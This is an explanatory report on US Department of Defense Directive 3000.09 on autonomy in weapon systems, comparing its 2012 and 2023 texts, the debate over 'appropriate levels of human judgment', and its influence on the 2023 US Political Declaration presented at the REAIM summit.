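# US DoD Directive 3000.09: the January 2023 revision and its links to the REAIM summit

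## What the directive requires and what changed in January 2023

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US military's policy on weapons that can pick out and attack targets without a further human command. The Pentagon first issued it on 21 November 2012 and issued a revised version on 25 January 2023, three weeks before REAIM, the first summit on responsible military AI, opened in The Hague. A White House memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the policy again, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

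### What a directive is, and why the Pentagon wrote this one

A directive is one of several kinds of "issuance", the standing documents in which the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense set policy for the department. Directive 3000.09 binds every part of the Department of Defense, including the Secretary's own office, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, and the defence agencies. It does not apply to the rest of the government. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been active in the use of armed drones, and that no government-wide policy covers policing or border control. Under the Pentagon's current rulebook, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), issuances apply only to the department's own components, and direction to the public or to other agencies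 goes into the Code of Federal Regulations.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had the narrow stated purpose of reducing the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that nobody meant to attack. Its glossary lists such failures, including human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys, cyber-attacks and unexpected situations on the battlefield. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) observed that no country had announced a policy on fully autonomous weapons before the directive.

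The 2012 directive restricted neither the development nor the use of autonomous weapons, according to Kahn (2023) in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, but people misread it almost at once. Human Rights Watch described it as a moratorium, though Kahn noted that its limited lifespan was standard for all Pentagon directives. Inside the department, many officers took it for a ban. In a 2022 CSIS commentary, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, Gregory Allen quoted an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who believed that policy obliged him to keep a human "within the decision cycle". No such rule existed, and the directive expressly exempted the kind of defence he worked on from extra review.

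The legal reason for the revision was a deadline. The Department of Defense's *DoD Issuances Program* (2016), the rulebook then in force, required officials to process an issuance for cancellation on its tenth anniversary unless someone approved an extension. The 2012 directive reached that age in November 2022. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and oversaw the rewrite, told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*. The department's press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, also cited changes in the department and in the world, and quoted Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks on "dramatic advances in technology".

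Horowitz (2025) gave a fuller account of the reasons for the revision in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He argued that the misreadings alone justified a rewrite, but he also cited other reasons. Progress in AI had made some weapons possible that were once science fiction, and the war in Ukraine had shown how electronic warfare cuts the link to remotely piloted systems. The department had also adopted AI principles and created a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In addition, the 2012 text required approval from three officials, and the Pentagon had split one of their posts in two in 2018.

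### Three classes of weapon

The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons by who chooses the target.

- An **autonomous weapon system** can, once someone has activated it, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. It still chooses its own targets; the operator holds a veto.
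- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

Semi-autonomous weapons may, on their own, track and identify possible targets, rank the targets an operator has chosen, time the shot and steer to impact. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch, provided that tactics and procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen targets when it switches on.

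Much therefore depends on the term "specific target group", which the 2012 text used but never defined. The 2023 glossary defines it as a discrete group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, and adds that "a general class of targets or a specific type of target" does not qualify. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a clause-by-clause commentary, Scharre (2023), who led the 2012 drafting group, called this the most significant clarification in the directive. The definition leaves some hard cases unresolved. A Just Security article describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, the definition does not settle whether the drones may hunt them one by one as members of the original group. The article also treats it as uncertain whether "any armored vehicle" could be a target group, but the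 glossary is clear enough that it could not.

### The senior review

Some rules apply to every weapon the directive covers. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard whose meaning is disputed. Testing must be realistic and account for an enemy who adapts. People who authorise or operate the weapons must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

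Certain autonomous weapons then need approval from three senior officials, twice. The first approval comes before formal development, which for a major programme begins at a decision point called Milestone B and for others after the preliminary design review. The approvers are the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify seven points:

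1. The design allows appropriate human judgment in the way commanders plan to use the weapon.
2. The weapon will finish its engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander intends, or else stop or go back to the operator.
3. The design and the plan for its use take account of risks to people and things that are not targets.
4. Safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity features keep down the probability and consequences of failure.
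5. Plans exist for testing under realistic conditions, including enemy action.
6. If the weapon uses AI, plans exist to keep it consistent with the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles.
7. Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

The second approval comes before fielding. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the officials now review results instead of plans. Demonstrations must have shown that operators can exercise judgment and obey the law of war when using the weapon. Safety features must be in place, as must a system for detecting changes in the environment or data that could cause failures. Tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. The officials also check training, doctrine, the clarity of the controls, the AI principles again, and that the legal review is complete.

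Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of weapon from all this:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
2. operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed installations or platforms against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
3. operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
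4. autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, for which the 2012 text gave some electronic attack as an example.

An exempt weapon still goes through ordinary acquisition, testing and legal review. The 2023 text also requires the under secretary for acquisition to have programmes document why a weapon is exempt. Scharre likens this to adding a box to the acquisition form, so that nobody can overlook the question.

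The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any such waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

Allen and Horowitz disagree about how demanding the review process is. Allen called it "incredibly rigorous" and thought the strongest proof was that no part of the department had ever tried it. Horowitz called it "a simple checklist" based on existing rules. Allen's proof is weak because his own article quotes officers who believed that policy required a human in the decision, and they would have little reason to propose a weapon that needed the review. The public record is also thin. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, which could mean that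 no proposal had met the criteria or that those that did had received waivers. An official who briefed campaign groups in January 2023 declined to discuss individual weapons.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually (such as laser- or wire-guided munitions), mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapons. It leaves foreign sales to existing export procedures.

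The directive also does not ban any type of weapon in advance, including autonomous weapons that target people, though these must pass the senior review or obtain a waiver. Officials can still refuse approval, and a weapon that nobody could use lawfully would fail its legal review.

The directive's senior review starts only at formal development, so early research does not need it. Horowitz has said repeatedly that the directive does not cover science and technology work and places no limits on experiments or prototypes. This is right about the senior review, but the directive also governs design and testing. Its definition of "fielding" includes a prototype once a unit puts it to operational use, so such a prototype needs the second approval even if the programme calls it an experiment.

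### Three weapons on the flow chart

The 2023 text includes a one-page flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. Officials answer four questions. Is the weapon only semi-autonomous, or already covered by an earlier approval? Is it a supervised system that defends staffed bases or crewed ships or vehicles against incoming materiel? Is it a supervised system that defends uncrewed vehicles against materiel? Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel? If the answer to any of these is yes, the weapon goes through ordinary acquisition without the senior review.

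The first example is a homing missile that a soldier fires at a tank he or she has selected. The missile steers itself and may be impossible to recall after launch, but it is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. If it also has no autonomous mode, the answer to the first question is yes.

The US Navy has deployed the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that shoots at missiles and aircraft close to the ship, since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode in which it selects its own targets, which makes it an autonomous weapon. It still needs no senior review, because an operator supervises it, its targets are materiel, and it defends a crewed ship against attacks that leave only seconds to respond. Horowitz also uses the Phalanx as an example of an autonomous weapon that needs no senior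 review. It would need one if the Navy wanted it to select people as targets.

The third weapon is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area and dives on what it finds. Suppose its operator sends it to find any tank of a given model. A model of tank is a type of target, which the glossary excludes from "specific target group", so the operator has not selected the targets and the munition is autonomous. It isn't defending anything, so neither exemption for defence applies, and its warhead rules out the last exemption. All four answers are no, so the munition must go to the senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A video link and an abort button would not change this, because supervision exempts an autonomous weapon only when it is defending something.

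Weapons of this general kind have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy loiters for up to nine hours, waits for emissions that match its library of enemy radar signatures, and attacks the source. Allen cites it to show that autonomy does not require machine learning.

### The two texts compared

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
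| Approval before fielding | The same three officials | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; Vice Chairman |
| Points to verify | Five, then six | Seven, then seven |
| Help for programme offices | None | Working group, flow chart and a named office for requests |
| Artificial intelligence | No mention | AI Ethical Principles; tests specific to AI |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
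| Modified weapons | New tests, but no stated trigger for a new review | New tests, and a new review if the change is substantial |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt if supervised and only against materiel |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not choose new targets | No equivalent rule |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover legal review | No stated exception |
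| Person at the controls | "Human operator" | "Operator", defined as a person |

The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group includes staff from the policy, acquisition, research, general counsel, AI and testing offices, and from the Joint Staff. It supports the senior officials during a review and, when a military service asks, advises whether a weapon needs one, but it makes no decisions itself.

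The AI Ethical Principles date from February 2020, but their relationship to the autonomy policy was unclear until the revision. The five principles require AI to be *responsible*, with personnel exercising judgment and answering for its use; *equitable*, with deliberate steps against unintended bias; *traceable*, so that staff understand and can audit it; *reliable*, with defined uses and testing throughout its life; and *governable*, so that people can switch off a system that misbehaves. The revision also added tests to confirm that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data.

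These duties apply to weapons that contain AI, while the senior review applies to weapons that choose their own targets. A missile that uses machine learning to recognise images, fired at a tank its operator chose, must pass the AI tests but doesn't need senior review. A Harpy-like weapon running conventional software would need senior review but not the AI tests, because it chooses its own targets.

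Allen warned in 2022 that a full review for every software update or retrained model would become an insurmountable barrier. The 2023 text requires a new review of a modified weapon only when changes to the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside what officials previously approved. It sets no threshold for the size of those changes. A weapon that gains an autonomous function for the first time also needs review, however long it has been in service, unless an exemption applies.

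The exemption for uncrewed vehicles loosens the rules, because the 2012 text required senior approval for a supervised weapon defending a robot vessel. Scharre noticed that the new exemption also omits the requirement, which applies to crewed ships and bases, that the weapon be intercepting a sudden or massed attack. Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". He said a robot dog carrying supplies and an autonomous cannon could wander near enemy tanks and fight them without senior approval of the weapon. The exemption still requires an operator who can stop the engagement.

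The 2023 text omits two safeguards from the 2012 directive. One required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not engage targets that no authorised operator had selected. The 2023 definitions preserve part of this protection, because a weapon designed to choose new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and so loses the exemption from review for semi-autonomous weapons.

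Under the 2012 directive, the Deputy Secretary could waive every review requirement except the legal review. The 2023 directive allows the legal checks to be waived too. But a separate paragraph, not covered by the waiver, still requires the military services to conduct legal reviews of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon they acquire or modify, so a waiver removes only the senior officials' check that this has been done. A waiver may also be easier to request. The 2012 text named three officials joined by "and", while the 2023 text names four joined by "or", which Scharre reads as letting any one of them ask alone.

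Critics found softer wording elsewhere. Testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, but now they have to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do. Scharre and Human Rights Watch both consider this a weakening, though the section on testing still uses "ensure". Human Rights Watch also feared that a reworded definition of "unintended engagement" would leave out harm to civilians from damaged infrastructure, but this seems overstated because the definition still covers unacceptable collateral damage. The change from "human operator" to "operator" has also drawn suspicion, but the glossaries in both versions define an operator as a person.

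### Three readings of the revision

Horowitz described the new text to reporters as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". The revision left the core definition of an autonomous weapon and the human judgment standard unchanged. The uncrewed-vehicle exemption and the rule on modified weapons are harder to call minor, because both change which weapons go to the senior officials for review.

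Scharre thought the main gain was practical. The 2012 directive, which he helped write, required a review without explaining how to start one or whom to approach, and he said the revision was "putting in place the mechanics". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association interpreted the change differently. He told Breaking Defense that he thought the extra pages, though they might look like more regulation, were meant as "a green light to commanders and project managers", who could now proceed knowing which criteria they had to meet.

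## The dispute over "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The revision did not change the directive's central sentence, which requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre wrote in his 2023 commentary that the phrase had been a centrepiece of the US position in UN talks, and that changing it would have been very significant. The directive defines neither "appropriate levels" nor "judgment", and critics doubt that the phrase rules out any weapon.

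### What the phrase governs

The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a rule about weapon design and operator training. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 text, the military departments must design weapons that allow such judgment. They must also certify that operators have trained in a weapon's capabilities, doctrine and tactics so that the operators can exercise that judgment. Where a weapon needs senior review, the reviewing officials check both the design and the training.

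The directive does not specify how much judgment a commander must exercise in a particular attack. Conduct falls under other rules, such as the law of war, a duty of "appropriate care", and a requirement that combatant commanders use each weapon in keeping with its testing and training.

The background to the training duty includes past studies of accidents with automation, such as cases in which Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), which the United States submitted to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, says these studies showed that operator error often causes failures. The paper is the fullest official defence of the human judgment standard.

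### Loops, control and judgment

People often use "appropriate levels of human judgment" interchangeably with other expressions, including human "in the loop" and human "on the loop." A human in the loop must approve each engagement, while a human on the loop watches and can step in. The directive uses neither of these mostly academic terms, but Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, matches them roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised classes.

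Supporters of a treaty use the term "meaningful human control". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of campaign groups, called on states to keep such control over target selection and every individual attack. In February 2023, Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign, counted more than 70 countries that considered a new treaty necessary. It also noted that "human control" was the more common term internationally.

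The Phalanx, the ship-defence gun that can choose its own targets in automatic mode, shows how far the terms differ.

| Term | Who uses it | What a person must do | Phalanx in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Academics, some officials | Approve each engagement | Fails |
| Human on the loop | Academics, some manufacturers | Watch, and be able to stop it | Passes |
| Meaningful human control | Campaign groups, many states | Control the use of force; versions differ on how closely | Depends on the version |
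| Appropriate levels of human judgment | United States | Whatever suits the weapon and setting | Passes |

### The case for a flexible standard

American diplomats objected early to the campaigners' term, "meaningful human control". In the US opening statement at the 2016 talks, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) called it subjective and hard to understand. He preferred "judgment" because the relationship between people and machines extends throughout a weapon's development and use, not only the moment of firing.

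The 2018 paper developed this into a full argument that "appropriate" is a deliberately flexible word, because the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon, the type of warfare, the setting and even the function within one weapon. The Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a gunner aiming by hand, so less human involvement is more appropriate there. The United States expected such cases to become more common as the technology improved.

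The paper also separates judgment from control. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike that a machine recommends has control of the weapon but exercises "little, if any, judgment". Taking control away from a person can also serve human intentions. For example, a US Air Force system takes control of an aircraft when a crash into the ground is imminent and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

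On this view, a commander can exercise judgment before the weapon chooses a target. If an autonomous weapon can operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex, the commander has already judged that the whole area is a lawful target, much as an artillery officer does before shelling it. A weapon might instead look for a radar signal that civilian equipment does not normally emit. In either case, the weapon need not determine whether its target is a military objective, because a person decided that when choosing the area or the signal. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) accordingly included, among the uses of autonomy, striking specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating the weapon.

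American officials also did not accept that such weapons leave nobody to blame. Machines are not "intervening moral agents", in the 2018 paper's words, so the people who use them remain responsible for the legal judgments.

Others objected to fixed rules on practical grounds. Kahn argued that outright bans risk overlooking differences between technologies, and so failing to cover the most common military uses of autonomy and leaving loopholes for states that want the weapons anyway. The *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank where Scharre works, favoured focusing on the human role over a ban based on the technology of the day, because technology improves.

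The argument from existing defences is strongest against the strictest form of control. If a person had to control every individual attack, the Phalanx could not stop missiles that arrive faster than a crew can respond. The argument is weaker against the later proposals. Human Rights Watch conceded in 2023 that an exemption for weapons defending against incoming materiel "may be legitimate". Meier had also told the 2016 meeting that Patriot and Aegis were not "lethal autonomous weapons" and fell outside the subject of the talks, so a treaty with the scope he described would not have covered them.

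### The case against it

Human Rights Watch's main complaint was that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" is or who decides. Who decides is partly clear, since senior officials decide for weapons that need their review and the military services decide for the rest through ordinary acquisition. But the text gives programme offices no measure of whether a weapon allows enough judgment, and outsiders cannot infer one from past decisions because the Pentagon does not discuss individual reviews.

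The American position partly supports the charge that the phrase excludes nothing. The 2018 paper describes the wording as a "deliberate decision to permit" weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions". It gives one example of too little judgment, an operator who approves strikes by reflex, but the directive does not include it.

Other clauses in the directive do set limits. As Scharre pointed out, its restrictions on time and area mean that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon with no bounds on where or how long it searches for targets. The human judgment phrase arguably adds little to these limits. Tan found the rival phrase, "meaningful human control", equally ambiguous.

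Human Rights Watch also argued that "control" is the better word because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. A commander's judgment may be sound at launch, but the facts can then change. The 2018 paper itself notes that if the two sides agree a ceasefire after a commander authorises an attack, the strike could count as an unintended engagement even though it hits the authorised target. The United States answers that the weapon must finish within the time the commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator, but this helps only if the commander set a short enough limit. The directive also provides for some physical control. It requires clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off, and the AI principles require that people can deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

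### Did the 2023 wording loosen the standard?

Human Rights Watch's review picked out several changes of language, and they differ a good deal in weight.

The removal of "human" before "operator" matters least, since both glossaries define an operator as a person. Human Rights Watch acknowledged the 2023 definition, and the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* includes "person" in brackets after "operator" in the definition it quotes. The central phrase still contains "human judgment".

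The change from "shall" to "will" is also weak evidence. Human Rights Watch read "shall" as a legal obligation and "will" as a prediction. A Pentagon official told campaign groups that the department made the change to follow its style guide, which does include an instruction not to use "shall". The 2012 directive had already used "will" for binding duties, including rigorous weapons testing.

Human Rights Watch cited the removal of "control" from a clause about failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". That clause concerned hijacking, and the 2023 text still addresses the danger as interference by unauthorised parties. The word also remains in the provision that matters most for targeting, which classes a weapon as semi-autonomous only if "operator control is retained" over the choice of targets. But the official's explanation shows that the drafters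 were doing more than tidying the text. He said that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment", and that it was cleaner to remove it. The deletion is consistent with the position American diplomats had taken in Geneva for years.

The revision also adds a more substantive sentence to the definition of "failure", under which minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, rather than reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging. Human Rights Watch replied that never engaging may be the right answer for a weapon that lacks meaningful human control or targets people. The directive doesn't set an acceptable level, though it makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

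The 2023 revision also redefined "target selection". The 2012 directive had defined it as the "determination" that someone or something is to be attacked, and the revision changed this to the "identification" of a target for engagement. The new word suggests recognition rather than a decision. Since an autonomous weapon is one that can "select and engage" targets, more machines might now count as autonomous. The effect is uncertain, however, because semi-autonomous weapons may still identify potential targets on their own.

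### Machines that select people

A loitering munition might search a fixed area for an hour and attack any enemy radar it detects. The Pentagon can say that the commander exercised judgment over the use of force by choosing the area, the hour and the signal. The campaign's 2016 demand for control over every individual attack would prohibit the munition, because nobody controls which radar it hits. Human Rights Watch's 2023 proposal would allow it only with meaningful human control, so the answer depends on whether choices made at launch count as such control.

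The Pentagon applies the same standard to a munition that searches for armed men, and the weapon may go ahead if it passes the senior review or gets a waiver. Human Rights Watch would ban it, whatever judgment the commander exercised. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called weapons that could by themselves target and attack people "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable". No definition of "appropriate" would settle this disagreement, because the critics object to the kind of target as well as the amount of human involvement.

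Some soldiers think the need for human judgment depends on the setting. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) described leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place. He authorised fire on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse a sensor, but would keep people in every lethal decision in close ground combat. He argues that computation cannot supply the judgment needed to tell whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

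His story fits that conclusion poorly, because a human made the mistake with good information, and Ramos concedes that AI might have flagged the contradictions. It does support a narrower point about responsibility, since he told his commander at once that the decision had been his.

### How officials and companies read the phrase

The misreading that the 2023 revision was meant to correct has persisted. After the White House ordered a new revision in June 2026, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive does not require this, and it sets out how to get approval for weapons that choose their own targets. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to launch, but that is not what "in the loop" usually means. A senator or journalist could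 reasonably have taken the statement as a promise that someone approves every strike.

The same confusion appeared in the February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that frontier AI was not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He also said that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and offered to help make them more reliable. Because he objected to the state of the technology, his position is closer to the Pentagon's flexible standard than to the campaigners' ban.

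Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which refers to the directive. OpenAI ruled out the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons and promised a human in the loop "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The directive does not require human control of autonomous weapons. As Transformer observed, it prohibits neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous systems and calls for appropriate human judgment in both. A promise tied to the directive therefore does not guarantee that a human will approve a strike. OpenAI also relied on keeping its models in the cloud and off the weapons. Anthropic rejected that distinction, because networks can link drones in the field to models in data centres.

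### Where the weapon system ends

Software that recommends targets plainly raises the problem of a person reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams work at once, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on a target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the concern from a Washington hearing that September. A person who approves each recommendation is in the loop, but may exercise almost none of the judgment that the 2018 paper describes.

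The directive is a poor tool for this problem because it covers only weapon systems. In Just Security, Tan urged the Pentagon to use the new revision to state where AI "agents" that plan and carry out several steps of an operation would fall, and to specify how narrowly an operator must define a "specific target group". In his example of a drone swarm hunting scattered tanks, it is unclear whether the commander would be accountable for an unlawful attack.

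Tan also pointed out that a weapon's class can depend on how a military operates it. The American manufacturer Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that a person still made the final decision to attack. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on whether any mode is "intended" to be autonomous, so whether a weapon qualifies could depend on what the programme office records as its intention.

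CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, proposed a larger change. They argued that the directive's definition already depends on who selects and engages targets, not on hardware, but that people still apply it to the drone or missile. In Ukraine, where drones fly about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, software such as the Ukrainian system Delta combines sensor feeds and coordinates the drones. Bondar and Mande expect such software to start choosing targets without an operator. They would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, whether inside a munition or commanding one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

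They added that this would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, but their definition is narrower than that. Software that recommends a target and waits for approval does not engage the target itself, so the definition would not address most of the concern about rushed approvals in Iran. Unlike the campaigners, CSIS wants the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner, arguing that Russia is already learning from its use in combat. Under the existing rules, though, the wider definition would bring offensive command software under the senior review, and substantial changes to the software's algorithms could require a new review.

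## From the directive to the Political Declaration at The Hague

Three weeks after the Pentagon reissued the directive, the United States asked other governments to accept a set of military AI guidelines with some of the same wording. It did so at REAIM, the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch foreign and defence ministries co-hosted with South Korea in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023.

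### Two documents in one day

The Government of the Netherlands counted about 2,000 delegates at the REAIM summit, from governments, companies, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. Most of the programme was public, but representatives of 80 states met in private on the second day, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The summit covered all kinds of military AI, whereas UN talks had dealt mainly with autonomous weapons.

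The participating states produced a joint Call to Action. Just Security counted 57 endorsing states, including China and the United States. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023), the Dutch foreign minister put the number at more than 60. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse it. The endorsing states agreed to little more than continuing to talk and sharing knowledge, and the Call invites states to write their own national policies.

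The United States alone presented the second document, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control and international security, announced it and invited all states to join, Sterling reported for Reuters. Its twelve non-binding guidelines were far more specific than anything in the Call.

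Neither the Call nor the Declaration mentions the other. Both came out at the end of the summit, so the United States can hardly have drafted the Declaration in reply to the Call, although Hoekstra thanked it for having "already responded". Jenkins said that the summit had inspired the Declaration, that it was a US document for the time being, and that her government would take comments from other states.

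### The people behind both texts

Horowitz, who oversaw the rewriting of the directive, also wrote the Declaration, according to Penn Global's *Rules of Engagement*, a profile from the university where he teaches. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, credit a wider group across the Defense and State departments and allied governments. Shawn Steene, who was a senior adviser on autonomous weapons in the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, helped develop the Declaration himself. The directive also originated in that office.

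*U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reported that Sasha Baker, the Pentagon's policy chief, described the Declaration as building on the department's AI principles and its policies on autonomy in weapons. *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (CNAS, April 2023), a commentary, named three sources for the Declaration: the AI Ethical Principles of 2020, the 2022 plan for putting them into practice, and Directive 3000.09.

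Some of the language had already spread through NATO, which adopted its own AI principles in 2021. Horowitz said that their likeness to the Pentagon's was "not an accident", according to the US Air Force's Air Education and Training Command. NATO members that later endorsed the Declaration had therefore already accepted several of its ideas.

### Which clauses came from the directive

The directive reprints the AI Ethical Principles in full, so a clause of the Declaration may match the directive only because both copied the principles. The table below therefore separates the principles from the directive's own rules, which are labeled "Directive". It uses the twelve guidelines as they appear in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The last column shows what happened to each clause in the version that other states endorsed that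 November.

| February 2023 clause | Closest US source | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews | Directive and the Pentagon's law-of-war policy | "Effective steps" became "appropriate steps" |
| Human control over nuclear weapons decisions | 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Removed |
| Senior oversight of high-consequence uses | Directive | Kept, but no longer for "all" such capabilities |
| States adopt and publish AI principles | No matching rule | "Publish" removed |
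| Appropriate care, including human judgment | AI principles, with a phrase from the directive | Human judgment removed |
| Steps against unintended bias | AI principles | "Deliberate" became "proactive" |
| Auditable methods and data | AI principles | Transparency added |
| Training for users and approvers | Directive | Automation bias added |
| Explicit, well-defined uses | AI principles | Unchanged |
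| Testing across the life cycle | AI principles; directive for safety monitoring | Monitoring became an example |
| Ability to deactivate | AI principles | Became an example of a safeguard |
| More talks, including on exports | No matching rule | Talks moved to a list of commitments; exports removed |

The Political Declaration borrows most clearly from the directive in its clause on senior oversight. The AI principles contain nothing like this clause, and Steene and Jenks cite the directive's senior reviews as an example of what it means.

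The Declaration's training clause is also closer to the directive than to the principles. The directive requires training and doctrine that teach operators and commanders the "capabilities, and limitations" of a weapon's autonomy. The Declaration includes the same two terms in its clause on training anyone who uses military AI or approves its use. The principles require only "an appropriate understanding of the technology".

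The Declaration's clause on testing draws on two sources. Its first sentence comes almost word for word from the principle that AI should be "reliable". The second covers systems that keep learning after deployment, and calls for monitoring to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The directive uses the same words in its rule for weapons modified after operational testing.

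The directive's own rule on deactivation calls for clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off. The Declaration instead follows the "governable" principle, including the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences".

The Political Declaration's clause on legal review is harder to trace to the directive. The directive requires legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, but it does so under the Pentagon's general law-of-war policy, the source Steene and Jenks cite. American diplomats could therefore have offered this clause even if Directive 3000.09 had never existed.

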